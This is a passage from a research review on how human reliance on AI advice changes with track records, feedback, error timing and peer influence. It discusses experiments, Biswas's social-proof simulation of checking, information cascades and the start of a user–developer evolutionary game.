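Experiment 2 also bears on the trap of unnoticed errors, in which people keep accepting bad advice because they miss too many of the AI's mistakes. Participants noticed some difference in accuracy. In the first four conversations, they switched to the assistant's answer in 83% of disagreements when it was always right, but in only 53% when it was always wrong. Afterwards, they said that the assistant that was always wrong had made errors more often. Yet 89% took that assistant's advice in the fifth conversation.

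So they resisted particular false claims without judging the assistant to be less reliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If this is common, the trap is wider than the small model implies, because its width depends on the share of errors that people count against the AI, which may be well below the share they notice.

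Fluent argument makes people more likely to accept advice, but it doesn't seem to change how they use the assistant's record. Half of the participants in Experiment 3 got a one-line hint naming an answer instead of a conversation. They took the final advice 17% of the time, compared with 42% after a conversation. With feedback, reliance on hints was 25% after a perfect record and 6% after four errors. The record's effect on the odds of switching did not differ significantly between hints and conversations. A modeller could reasonably treat conversation and the record as separate influences, where conversation raises overall acceptance and the record shifts it up or down.

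These experiments probably overstate how easily people follow a bad AI at work. Nobody paid the participants for right answers, the conversations in Experiment 1 averaged little more than a minute, and participants could not look anything up. An analyst whose bonus depends on her demand estimates would presumably try harder. But she may wait months for the feedback that participants got within seconds.

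### Human advisers and algorithm aversion

In Experiment 4, some participants discussed the questions with another participant, who had the same instructions as the AI to argue for a given answer. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a human. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In the final conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, reliance averaged about 71% for the AI and 48% for humans. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed, before either adviser had a track record, reliance was already higher for the AI, at 83% compared with 50% for humans.

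The advisers' arguments are a likelier explanation for this than the label "AI". GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. The human advisers were also not experts and had to argue against their own answer about half the time, so the result may not apply to an analyst who asks an experienced colleague for advice. The label doesn't seem to explain the difference. Jones and colleagues did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, and nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI. People with a human adviser were split about evenly, but those who wrongly believed they were talking to an AI were no easier to persuade.

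Older research suggests that people will rely less on an AI after seeing it make mistakes. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion" and argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", finding that people gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. The two results are compatible because participants in the later work had generally not watched the algorithm fail. Together, they suggest that people start out favourable to an algorithm and lose confidence in it after seeing errors, much as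 participants did with the half-right chatbot.

Experiment 4 partially supports the 2015 asymmetry. Reliance on a half-right AI fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while reliance on half-right humans fell only from 50% to 45%. The difference in reliance between advisers with perfect and half-right records was also significantly larger for the AI. But reliance on the AI started higher, so it had more room to fall. Even after two revealed errors in four conversations, people accepted the AI's advice about as often as that of humans with a perfect record (51%). The experiment was not a direct replication because participants did not have to choose between an AI and a human adviser. Still, it suggests that people can lose confidence in an AI faster than in a human without becoming averse to the AI.

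### Whether people revise their estimate at all

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a separate paper from the simulation by Biswas, examines the beliefs people form about an AI as they learn how far to rely on it. It reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people found grammar errors, planned travel and answered questions about images with AI help. Each person did ten trials of each task, for 7,200 trials in all. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

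To judge these reports, Biswas and colleagues calculate how far an ideal learner's belief would move, using the same Beta rule as the small model. The rule treats the starting belief as a number of earlier observations, $S$ (four for Beta(3,1)). Where possible, they estimated $S$ from what participants said, before each task, they would believe after a single right or wrong answer. In most of the remaining cases, they used $S = 10$.

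On average, reported beliefs moved about half as far as this rule implies, with a slope of 0.494. However, 67.3% of the reports did not change at all after feedback, and among those that did, the slope was 0.949, very close to the ideal. So a person who should lower her estimate by ten points is more likely to leave it alone or lower it by about the full ten than to lower it by five.

The figure of 0.949 makes the learners look somewhat better than they were, because it covers only the occasions on which they changed their reports. An unchanged report also does not prove that the underlying belief was unchanged. Someone whose estimate slips from 80% to 78% may not bother to move the slider. Biswas and colleagues say that their data cannot separate real inertia from rounding, fatigue or small unreported changes. They call the pattern a "gate" without claiming that people have an actual mental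 switch.

They estimate the gate with two regressions. One predicts whether a report changes from the size of the surprise, which is the distance between the person's expectation and what happened (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The other uses only the reports that changed and predicts how far they moved and in which direction. For someone who expects the AI to be right 90% of the time, a right answer is a surprise of 0.1 and a wrong answer a surprise of 0.9. With the estimated coefficient of 1.332, the odds that she changes her report are $e^{1.332 \times 0.8} \approx 2.9$ times as high after a wrong answer as after a right one. If she changes it, her new report is about 19 points lower after a wrong answer than after a right one.

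People with high expectations are therefore more likely to register the AI's failures than its successes, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw reliance fall more readily than it rose. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* also links changes in trust to what people expected of the AI, in a task where they had to spot deepfakes. The gate also creates a bias. Suppose it works as estimated, about a third of reports move overall, and each move covers a fixed fraction of the gap. By a rough calculation, a person using an AI that is right 80% of the time would then settle on an estimate of its accuracy of about 73%. In the small model, where she is right 70% of the time alone, she would still accept the advice, but only by a narrow margin. There may be no such bias if people do make small changes to their estimates and just don't report them to the experimenter.

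Participants changed their reports on about 37% of the first three trials of a task and on roughly 29% to 33% of later ones. Early results may therefore have more influence, though Biswas and colleagues caution that the pattern could also reflect the particular order of successes and failures. For 42 of the 240 participants, a flat line best described their reports in all three tasks, while for 125 it was not the best description in any of them. Those who never moved had seen results just as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 points, compared with 21.1 for the others, although the two groups had started out about equally far off. If those reports reflect real beliefs, these people keep the expectation they arrived with, and no amount of ordinary experience in such a session would bring them into line with other users of the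 same AI.

### From belief to the next decision

The population models require that revising a belief changes what a person does next. Biswas and colleagues provide only descriptive evidence on this. People changed their reported estimates on 30% of the trials in which they delegated to the AI and on 33% of the trials in which they did not. Visible learning was therefore about as common when people used the advice as when they refused it, but these rates do not show whether people who lowered their estimates then delegated less.

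*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made 30 decisions in a row. For each decision, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, answered again, and then learned the correct answer. After each decision, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. One group were medical doctors, who made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 71% of the time.

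People's reported trust after one decision was strongly correlated with whether they accepted the AI's advice on the next. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Part of this could be because some doctors are consistently more trusting than others. But if a doctor's trust rises and falls with the AI's recent results, a lucky run of correct diagnoses makes her more likely to accept the next wrong one, and an unlucky run of wrong diagnoses makes her more likely to reject a correct one.

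The doctors were also less likely to accept wrong advice than participants in the chatbot experiments. Even when their trust was high, they rejected about three quarters of the AI's wrong diagnoses in cases where they had initially disagreed with it. They were professionals working on familiar problems, received a small bonus for correct decisions, and saw a recommendation with a confidence figure instead of a persuasive argument. Any of these could account for the difference. If a population model takes its starting level of acceptance from one of these settings, that level may not hold in the other.

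### Early and late errors

If early experiences determine how much people eventually rely on an AI, an early error should do more lasting damage than the same error later. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 208 people who judged 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing advice from an algorithm. The algorithm performed well overall but made errors either early or late. Participants' reported trust fell significantly in both cases and soon recovered. Their reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

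Kahr and colleagues interpret this as people building up trust that later makes them more tolerant of errors. The Beta rule produces the same pattern without assuming any change in tolerance. Someone who starts at Beta(3,1) expects 75% accuracy, and if the first answer is wrong, her estimate drops by 15 points, to 60%. If she first sees ten right answers, her estimate rises to 93%, and an error then lowers it by only 6 points. In either case, her estimate after ten right answers and one wrong one is 87%, so the timing of the error has no lasting effect.

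A learner who gives extra weight to recent results ends with a lower estimate of the AI's accuracy after the late error than after the early one. With the Q-learning rule from the first section, a learning rate of 0.2 and the same starting estimate of 75%, her estimate after all eleven answers is 96% with the early error and 78% with the late one. The timing of the measurement can therefore reverse the result. A student project presented by the Berlin University Alliance found higher trust ratings after an early error than after a late one, but no difference in how closely people followed the advice. If participants gave their ratings at the end, the effect of the early error had had time to fade. A short summary of Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports the opposite, that early mistakes reduce trust more, even if the AI is accurate afterwards. Neither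 source deserves as much weight as the legal-case experiment.

Trust can also grow, at least when the AI is accurate. In an earlier study by Kahr's group, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated jail terms in 20 criminal cases with advice from either a more accurate or a less accurate model. With the more accurate model, people's reported trust rose over the session, while the trust shown in their behaviour did not decline. This fits the idea that reliance starts near its maximum while reported trust still has room to rise.

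On this evidence, an early error probably does more harm at first than a late one, and people recover within about a dozen cases if the AI performs well. The finding that late errors reduce reliance less is based on the drop after early errors being statistically significant and the drop after late errors not being so, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two. Recovery is probably slower when an error has serious consequences or when the AI was confidently wrong.

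### What one session can show about path dependence

These experiments keep giving people evidence about the AI whether or not they take its advice. The participants studied by Biswas and colleagues saw whether the AI had been right even when they had refused its answer, and those in the legal-case experiment saw its advice on every case. The hot stove effect occurs only if people who stop using the AI also stop learning about it. In the small model, someone who quits after one wrong answer comes back once she has seen another five to seven answers, which fits within a session of 14 cases. At work, she might close the assistant and never see those answers. Quick recovery in the laboratory is therefore only weak evidence that she would recover outside it.

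The chatbot experiments show that history matters, but they test this only over a very short period. In Experiment 3, people with feedback responded differently to the same kind of wrong advice depending on four earlier conversations, which is outcome dependence in Page's sense. To show that the long-run result also depends on the past, Jones and colleagues would have had to give both groups an equally good assistant afterwards and see whether the gap between 67% and 21% closed. Without feedback, there was no such gap. This suggests that slow or missing feedback could produce high reliance whatever people's early experiences were, at least on questions where they feel unsure. Feedback makes early experiences matter, but it also lets people correct a false impression.

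The experiment on error timing comes closest to a test of path dependence, because it varies when errors occur in the series and tracks what happens next. The 30-decision design could go further, because Srinivasan and Thomason prepared ten sequences of problems and AI answers for each task and assigned participants to them at random. With enough participants per sequence, a researcher could check whether a run of errors in the first five answers still lowers acceptance 20 decisions later. A more demanding test, which would need to run for weeks, would randomize the first few answers, give everyone the same AI from then on, and hide the AI's results from people who choose not to use it.

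Most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place within single sessions, as de Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. One exception is a 2025 field study by Kahr and co-authors of logistics professionals who worked with an AI planning system. As de Jong summarizes it, the professionals came to trust the system over time although they recognized its imperfections, and their trust also depended on its transparency and consistency and on their own values. This gives some reason to hope that trust can recover after ordinary errors. But people who have worked with a system for a long time may be the ones whose early experiences with it were tolerable, and a study of them cannot show what happened to people who gave up on it.

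The laboratory participants also made their decisions without seeing whether other people accepted the same AI's advice. In an office, an analyst who has lost confidence in the assistant may start using it again because her colleagues do, or they may stop using it because she did.

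## A simulation of users who see their peers accept AI answers unchecked

An analyst's colleagues can tell her how good they think the assistant is, and she can see whether they check its answers. Biswas's simulation includes both influences. It is an agent-based model, in which a computer tracks many individual users, each with their own beliefs, whereas the replicator equation tracks only the shares of a population. In the simulation, sharing opinions brings people's trust closer together but usually leaves average reliance unchanged, while seeing colleagues accept answers unchecked nearly ends checking.

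### Three actions, one of which reveals the truth

In each round, every user faces a task and either works alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks it before using it. Working alone pays less when tasks are hard. In simplified form, the appeal of the other two actions is

$$U_{accept} = t + su, \qquad U_{check} = t + r(1-t) - k$$

where $t$ is the user's trust, meaning the score she expects from an AI answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A check recovers a share $r$ of the score that AI errors would lose and has a cost $k$ in time and effort. The share of peers who accept unchecked is $u$, and $s$ is the strength of social proof. If $s = 0.6$ and all her peers accept unchecked, the sight of them adds as much to the appeal of accepting as six tenths of a right answer would.

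Users choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\theta U}$, where $U$ is the action's appeal and $\theta$ measures the user's decisiveness. If checking has an appeal of 0.7 and accepting 0.6, a user with $\theta = 10$ is about 2.7 times as likely to check as to accept, and a user with $\theta = 30$ is about 20 times as likely.

Users update their trust by Bayes' rule, but they learn whether the AI was right only when they check. In the small model, a person who accepted advice noticed some of its errors, but here someone who accepts everything learns as little as someone who refuses everything. Users do learn from checking, and average trust in a good AI rises from 0.375 to 0.871. With a poor AI, trust ends at 0.497 if users observe its quality through checks and at 0.534 if they do not, a surprisingly small difference.

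Over-reliance and regret are both measured in points per task, so an over-reliance of 0.30 means that unchecked answers lose 0.30 points per task, not that 30% of people over-rely.

Without social proof, task difficulty and AI quality largely determine both measures. Users tend to follow the AI both when only the AI is right and when only they would have been right, so part of their loss comes from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong items. Biswas also ran a Morris screening, which changes one input at a time from many starting points and averages the size of the effect. Over the full range of settings, difficulty and AI quality had the largest effects on over-reliance. In what Biswas calls the "danger zone", where the AI is poor and the tasks are hard, the effort of checking (average effect 0.15) and decisiveness (0.10) had the largest effects.

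### Why sharing opinions rarely changes the average

Biswas proves in a "mean-preservation" theorem that social learning brings people's levels of trust closer together without changing the average, provided that their opinions are unrelated to their position in the network. Under that condition, an enthusiast who talks to other analysts about the assistant would not raise the office's average trust in it.

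A rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 shows why. Each person repeatedly replaces her trust with a weighted average of her own trust and that of the people she listens to:

$$t_i^{new} = \sum_j w_{ij}\, t_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$, and each person's weights add up to one. If everyone is connected and gives some weight to her own view, trust converges on a single value, $\sum_i v_i t_i$, where $v_i$ is person $i$'s overall influence and the influences also add up to one. Influential people count for more, but if they are no more trusting than anyone else on average, the expected consensus is the ordinary average of everyone's starting trust.

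Suppose one of ten analysts has half the influence in the office. Her trust is 0.9 and everyone else's is 0.5, for an average of 0.54. The office converges on 0.70. If the influential analyst had been chosen at random, the expected consensus would be 0.54. Any one office could end up well above or below that, but the deviations cancel out across many offices.

The exception to the theorem is therefore a link between influence and opinion, and Biswas tested it by giving extreme opinions to hubs, the users with many connections. When users also learned from their own experience, high-trust hubs made almost no difference. Average trust ended at 0.516 compared with 0.513, and over-reliance at 0.313 compared with 0.303, because experience kept pulling everyone back to the AI's real quality. When users mostly passed on opinions, the hubs mattered:

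| Hubs | Final trust | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions unrelated to position | 0.530 | 0.299 |
| Careful | 0.455 | 0.272 |
| High-trust | 0.549 | little change |

Careful hubs affected over-reliance more because they moved some users from accepting to checking. In the danger zone, most users already leaned towards accepting, so more trust changed little. An employer who wants more checking would do better to start with the people others ask for advice. This should work best where staff hear opinions about the AI more often than they test it themselves.

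Reliance can change even when average trust doesn't. Suppose half of the analysts have a trust of 0.9 and half 0.3, and the chance that an analyst with trust $t$ accepts an answer unchecked is $1/(1+e^{-10(t-0.5)})$, which rises steeply around 0.5. About 98% of the trusting half accept and 12% of the others, or 55% overall. If they talk until everyone's trust is 0.6, then 73% accept. Average reliance hardly changed in Biswas's simulations, but it could in an office sharply divided about AI.

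### The tipping condition

Social proof has a much larger effect than shared opinions. When Biswas raises $s$ from 0 to 0.6 and keeps the AI and the users the same, the share of tasks on which users check the AI's answer falls from 0.29 to 0.002, and over-reliance rises from 0.30 to 0.52. Networks with hubs and random networks give the same results within the margin of error.

The mechanism is a feedback loop. Each user who stops checking makes unchecked acceptance more common, which makes it more appealing to her peers. A simplified version, with identical users who all see the whole population and never work alone, shows when such a loop can produce two stable states. By the choice rule above, the probability of accepting unchecked depends only on the difference in appeal:

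$$\frac{e^{\theta U_{accept}}}{e^{\theta U_{accept}} + e^{\theta U_{check}}} = \sigma(\theta(su - c)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $c = r(1-t) - k$ is the advantage of care, or how much better checking is than accepting when social proof plays no part. With a trust of 0.5, checks that recover 90% of the lost score and a checking cost of 0.15, $c$ is 0.30. The population stops changing when the share who accept equals the share that people see accepting:

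$$u = \sigma(\theta(su - c)).$$

The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve in $u$, and its steepest slope is $\theta s/4$. It can cross the straight line $u$ three times only if it is somewhere steeper than that line, which has slope 1, so two stable states require $\theta s > 4$. With $\theta = 10$, social proof $s$ must exceed 0.4.

The advantage of care must also lie in the right range. At the edges of this range the curve just touches the line, with a slope of exactly 1, so that $\theta s\, u(1-u) = 1$. For $\theta = 10$ and $s = 0.6$ this gives $u(1-u) = 1/6$, or $u \approx 0.21$ and $u \approx 0.79$. Solving the tipping condition for $c$ gives

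$$c = su - \frac{1}{\theta}\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

which is about 0.26 at the first value of $u$ and 0.34 at the second. Between these limits there are two stable states. At $c = 0.3$, about 7% accept unchecked in one of them and 93% in the other, and the population tips at 50%. Below 0.26 only the state with mostly unchecked use survives, and above 0.34 only the careful one.

With the example's settings for checks, two stable states exist only in a narrow range of trust, between about 0.45 and 0.55. If trust is slightly above this range, people stop checking wherever they start.

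The condition comes from *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, in which the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf studied people who want to conform to what others do. They found that several outcomes become possible once this desire exceeds a threshold. They assumed the same S-shaped curve, but according to *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions*, other distributions of individual differences also give multiple equilibria, and a population with two distinct clusters of people can have as many as five.

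### Why the full simulation has no hysteresis

In Biswas's test for hysteresis, the population ended in the same state whether it started with low or high trust, at every strength of social proof. Checking declined smoothly as social proof grew, even at $\theta = 30$. So early trust does not determine where this population ends up, though it can still reach near-total unchecked use.

Biswas says the simplified model has two stable states under strong coupling. Weak coupling can't explain their absence from the simulation, because with $\theta = 30$ and $s = 0.6$ the product $\theta s$ is 18, far above 4. A more likely reason is that the advantage of care, $c$, is too small. Two stable states require $c$ to be positive, between 0.26 and 0.34 at $\theta = 10$ and between about 0.13 and 0.47 at $\theta = 30$. Most users must choose to check when there is no social proof, so that social proof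 has a majority to overturn.

In the simulation, $c$ appears to have been zero or slightly negative. Without social proof, users checked 29% of the time and over-reliance was 0.30. A single unchecked answer can lose at most one point, so users must have accepted answers unchecked on at least 30% of tasks, and probably on many more, because even a poor AI is sometimes right. Setting $c = -0.03$ and $\theta = 10$ reproduces the simulated checking rates at two strengths of social proof, 4% at $s = 0.3$ and 0.2% at $s = 0.6$. With such a $c$, social proof pushes users further in the direction they already lean, and the population can end up in only one state.

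The simulation thus probably shows no hysteresis because of the settings Biswas chose. In a workplace where most people would check if left to themselves, such as an audit firm, the same mechanism could produce two stable states. Biswas's practical lesson is still plausible for other workplaces. Checking would decline gradually as social proof strengthens, which is harder to notice than a collapse.

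Hysteresis could also come from something that reliance wears down and that takes time to rebuild, as skill does in the models of Lambiotte and Frigerio and colleagues. Biswas's users lose no skill. Wang, in *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance*, describes a population in which AI use wears down "relational capital", the availability and quality of human support. Wang has in mind people who ask chatbots for advice and reassurance. As relational capital $R$ falls from 1 to 0, people take up AI faster and dependent users give it up more slowly. The number of new users that each user draws in when AI use is rare is

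$$\frac{\Lambda(\Gamma + \kappa)}{(\kappa + \delta)\Gamma}, \qquad \Lambda = \beta_0 + \beta_1(1-R), \quad \Gamma = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 R$$

where $\Lambda$ is the rate of uptake, $\Gamma$ the rate at which dependent users quit, $\kappa$ the rate at which casual users become dependent and $\delta$ the rate at which they stop. Suppose that $\beta_0 = 0.6$, $\beta_1 = \kappa = \delta = 0.5$, $\gamma_0 = 0.1$ and $\gamma_1 = 0.9$. Each user then draws in 0.9 others while human support is intact, so AI use fades away, but 6.6 others once that support has gone. Wang proves that for some parameters a stable state of human support coexists with a stable state of high AI reliance. Such a population recovers from a small disturbance, but a large one can push it into high reliance for good. Wang's model is also purely theoretical, and its assumption that AI use wears down human support does most of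 the work.

### How strong social proof is in an experiment

*Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (2024) gives a rough estimate of the strength of social proof. In its experiment, 254 people recruited online chose whether a bonus would depend on their own ten stock-price forecasts or on an algorithm's. Everyone learned how accurate the algorithm had been. Half also learned that about 36% of earlier participants had used it, and the others learned that about 71% had. The algorithm was chosen by 52% of the first group and 65% of the second.

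If the choice follows the same S-shaped curve, we can use these figures to check the tipping condition. The odds of choosing the algorithm were about 1.08 in the first group and 1.89 in the second. The logarithms of these odds differ by 0.56, and reported use differed by 0.36, so $\theta s \approx 0.56/0.36 \approx 1.6$. This is well below the threshold of 4, and the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 3. If later participants kept responding in this way to the actual share of users, use of the algorithm would settle at about 62% from any starting point.

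The experiment is only a rough guide to how people behave in an office. Participants read one sentence about strangers, while an analyst sees colleagues every day and may worry about looking slow. Participants also chose whether to use the algorithm, which is weak evidence about whether people check its answers. Still, the experiment doesn't support peer influence as strong as $\theta s = 6$, the level at which Biswas's simulated users practically stop checking.

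Social proof was also useful in this case because hearing that others used the algorithm reduced under-reliance. The algorithm's forecasts were off by \$10.90 on average, compared with \$20.51 for people who relied on themselves, but 41% of participants still turned it down.

### Colleagues' answers as evidence

In Biswas's model, social proof sways people without their needing a reason to follow others. People can also follow others for a good reason, because other people's decisions contain information. Economists call it an information cascade when people follow earlier decisions whatever their own information suggests. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to social media users who judge one after another whether a news story is true. Each user has a private impression of the story and sees the same AI verdict and all earlier judgments.

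Suppose private impressions are right with probability $q$ and the AI with probability $\alpha$, and everybody knows both numbers. If $\alpha \geq q$, the first user follows the AI even if it contradicts her own impression. The second user therefore learns nothing new from her judgment and is in the same position as the first. Everyone follows the AI, whether it is right or wrong, and nobody's impression ever becomes known. Lu and colleagues call the condition $\alpha \geq q$ the "Gateway".

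If the AI is slightly less accurate than a private impression, the first few users decide the outcome. The first user goes by her own impression. If she agrees with the AI, the two together outweigh any later impression, and everyone after her follows. If she disagrees, the second user also goes by her own impression. A second disagreement starts a cascade against the AI, whereas an agreement cancels the first user's judgment and the process starts again. Let $x$ be the probability that the crowd ends up right when the AI is right. Then

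$$x = q + (1-q)\,q\,x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{q}{1-q+q^2}.$$

By the same reasoning, the crowd corrects a wrong AI verdict with probability $q^2/(1-q+q^2)$. When $q = 0.7$, the crowd keeps a correct AI verdict 89% of the time and corrects a wrong one 62% of the time.

A better AI can thus make the crowd less accurate. When the AI is right 69% of the time, the crowd settles on the truth in about 80% of cases, but when the AI is right 71% of the time, everyone follows it and the crowd is right in only 71% of cases. Each person is right to follow the better of the two sources available to her, but the crowd loses information that would have helped those who came later. The AI has to be right about 84.5% of the time before a crowd that always follows it does better than one that still uses its own impressions.

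When users accept the AI's answers unchecked, their agreement is a poor sign that the AI is right. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time and each user alone is right 70% of the time. If eleven users copy the AI's answer, a manager who treats their judgments as independent will be more than 99.9% confident in it. The manager should be only 85% confident, because all eleven answers came from the same source.

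Lu and colleagues compared this theory with an earlier experiment that produced 480 sequences of judgments about news stories, each by 11 people. The AI was right 75% of the time, while people's first impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Rational users would have followed the AI every time. The average person who saw the AI's verdict after forming an impression gave it about half the weight of that impression, or roughly the weight of three or four earlier judgments. When people saw the verdict first, they gave it the weight of about six earlier judgments. A minority gave the AI enough weight to start a cascade by themselves.

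On average, then, these people relied on the AI too little. Four or five earlier users who agreed with each other could outweigh the AI's advice, although their judgments were much weaker evidence. The experiment shows that peers can influence whether someone accepts AI advice in a particular case. It doesn't test whether seeing others accept AI answers unchecked makes people stop checking, an effect that Biswas's result requires.

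### Visible checks, weaker social proof and cheaper checks

Biswas tested three remedies in the danger zone, starting from social proof of 0.3 for unchecked use.

| Remedy | Over-reliance | Checking rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Visible checking | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Weaker social proof | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Cheaper checking | – | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Making checks visible reverses the feedback loop, because users who see their peers check answers become more likely to check too. An office could do this by marking which figures in a report someone has checked. Weakening the social proof of unchecked use, for example by not showing how many colleagues accepted an answer, helped somewhat. Making checking easier tripled the checking rate but did not reduce regret. Biswas concludes that changing what users see others do is more effective than making checking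 easier.

The comparison is less clear than it appears in the table, because the remedies differ in strength. Visible checking had a strength of 1.0, more than three times the pull it had to overcome. At that strength, seeing everyone check is worth as much to a user as getting a right answer. Lowering the cost of checking can never add more than the cost itself. In the Morris screening, that cost ranked as the most important input in the danger zone, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that lowering it is the weakest remedy everywhere.

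The rise in regret from 0.22 to 0.24 also doesn't mean that making checking easier harmed anyone. Suppose accepting is worth 0.48 and checking 0.70, so someone who accepts has a regret of 0.22. If checking becomes easier and its value rises by 0.05 to 0.75, her regret rises to 0.27 because the option she passes up is now worth more, although her own payoff hasn't changed.

With weaker visibility, the result may depend on when an employer introduces it. Suppose visible checking adds $s_V(1-u)$ to the appeal of checking. In the two-action condition with $c = -0.03$, $s_V = 1.0$ leads to near-universal checking even if only 4% of people check at the start. With $s_V = 0.5$, checking rises to 99% in an office that starts at 50%, but only to about 5% in one that starts at 4%, because there are too few checks to see. This remedy creates the path dependence that the original simulation lacked, and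 it would be much easier to apply while people still check. Biswas likewise finds that checking recovers only partially with weaker visibility, and fully above a threshold.

Having everyone check is also not a sensible goal in general. Even in the danger zone it leaves a regret of 0.07, presumably because some checks are not worth making. With a better AI, the same remedy could make decisions worse. If the AI is right 95% of the time and a perfect check lowers the payoff by 0.1, accepting is worth 0.95 and checking is worth 0.90, but strong social proof could still make everyone check.

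An experiment with real people gives some reason for caution about showing users what their peers think. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that people who saw second opinions from peers relied less on an AI model, especially if the peers often disagreed with it. They over-relied less but under-relied more, with no significant change in appropriate reliance. However, these participants saw other people's answers, but not whether anyone had checked the AI. Seeing that peers had checked it might work better because it encourages people to find out whether the advice is right, while a dissenting opinion only gives them a reason to doubt it.

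### Effects of the fixed settings

Biswas has not fitted the model to data and presents its results as hypotheses about which kinds of remedy can work. The results depend on assumed strengths of social proof, which may be too high, judging by the stock-price experiment. Biswas proposes to estimate these strengths from records of AI-assisted work, by measuring how often people check AI answers and how that changes with what they see colleagues do. A field experiment lasting several months could vary whether staff see one another's checked or unchecked use of AI. Given the timing argument, it would make sense to run it in some teams that still check regularly and in others that have almost stopped.

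The network is fixed too, so users cannot choose whose work they see. In a real firm, an analyst who checks AI answers might move to a team that also checks them, where her colleagues' habits support her own. Such moves could preserve checking in some teams when it would have declined in a fixed network, while leaving other teams with nobody who checks.

The simulation keeps the AI's quality constant, so it probably underestimates the harm when users stop checking. At a checking rate of 29%, a user tests the assistant about once every three or four tasks and would soon notice if an update made it worse. At 0.2%, she tests it once in 500 tasks, so her trust could be out of date for a long time. The simulation also leaves out any effect of checking on the AI's quality, although a developer may well take more care if users check.

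## An evolutionary game between users who can check and developers who can cut safety

Unlike Biswas's simulation, *Trust or Check?* (Bashir and colleagues, 2026) includes developers, who may take less care if users don't check. Users decide whether to adopt an AI product and how often to check it, and developers decide whether to pay for safety. Even a small share of users who check can make safety profitable and so protect everyone else. But when most products are safe, each user does better by not checking, and developers then go back to cutting safety unless sanctions are strong.

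In this model, adopting a product means relying on whatever it delivers. A user who checks learns whether the developer kept the product safe, not whether a single answer is right. For example, the company behind the analyst's assistant might test each update on past demand figures before releasing it, or skip the tests to save money. The analyst could find out which it did by running such a test herself.

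### Trust as reduced checking

Trust has so far meant a person's expectation of how good the advice is, but in this model it means checking less. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) developed this definition in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, for games in which two partners meet repeatedly. Earlier models often treated cooperation as trust, so they couldn't be used to test whether trust leads to cooperation. Checking is easier to observe than an expectation, but under this definition an analyst who stops checking because she is busy counts as trusting, whatever she thinks of the assistant.

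In the game Perret and colleagues describe, a trusting player checks every move until her partner has cooperated often enough. She then checks only occasionally, and goes back to constant checking if she catches the partner cheating. Checking less saves effort, and it also means she misses some honest mistakes that would end cooperation between two players who reacted to every mistake.

### Five kinds of user and two kinds of developer

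Each user in Bashir and colleagues' model meets a developer at random and can use its product ten times. The developer's product is either safe all ten times or unsafe all ten times. Two kinds of user never check: one always adopts and the other never does. The other three adopt the product the first time and differ in how they check it afterwards:

- A constant checker checks every time and adopts only if the product was safe the time before. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat.
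- A trusting checker starts the same way, but after three safe uses she checks only a quarter of the time.
- A distrusting checker keeps checking a safe product every time. If the product is unsafe, she stops using it and, after three bad results, checks only a quarter of the time whether it has improved.

In the main examples, a user gains 4 each time she uses a safe product and $4\mu$ each time she uses an unsafe one, where $\mu$ is negative if unsafe AI is worse than no AI. With $\mu = -0.2$, she loses 0.8 per unsafe use. She also loses $k$ in time and effort each time she checks. The developer earns 4 per use. Safety costs it $c = 0.5$ whether or not the user adopts, and an unsafe developer pays a penalty $v$ each time someone uses its product. The table gives average payoffs over the ten occasions.

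| User | User's payoff, safe AI | User's payoff, unsafe AI | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 4 − v |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Constant checker | 4 − k | −0.08 − k | 3.5 | (4 − v)/10 |
| Trusting checker | 4 − 0.475k | −0.08 − k | 3.5 | (4 − v)/10 |
| Distrusting checker | 4 − k | −0.08 − 0.475k | 3.5 | (4 − v)/10 |

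Anyone who checks stops using an unsafe product after one use, so her loss of 0.8 averages 0.08 over ten possible uses. The trusting checker checks the first three uses and then a quarter of the remaining seven, which makes 4.75 checks in ten uses. Users and developers each copy more successful members of their own group, following the imitation rules described earlier.

### Three long-run states

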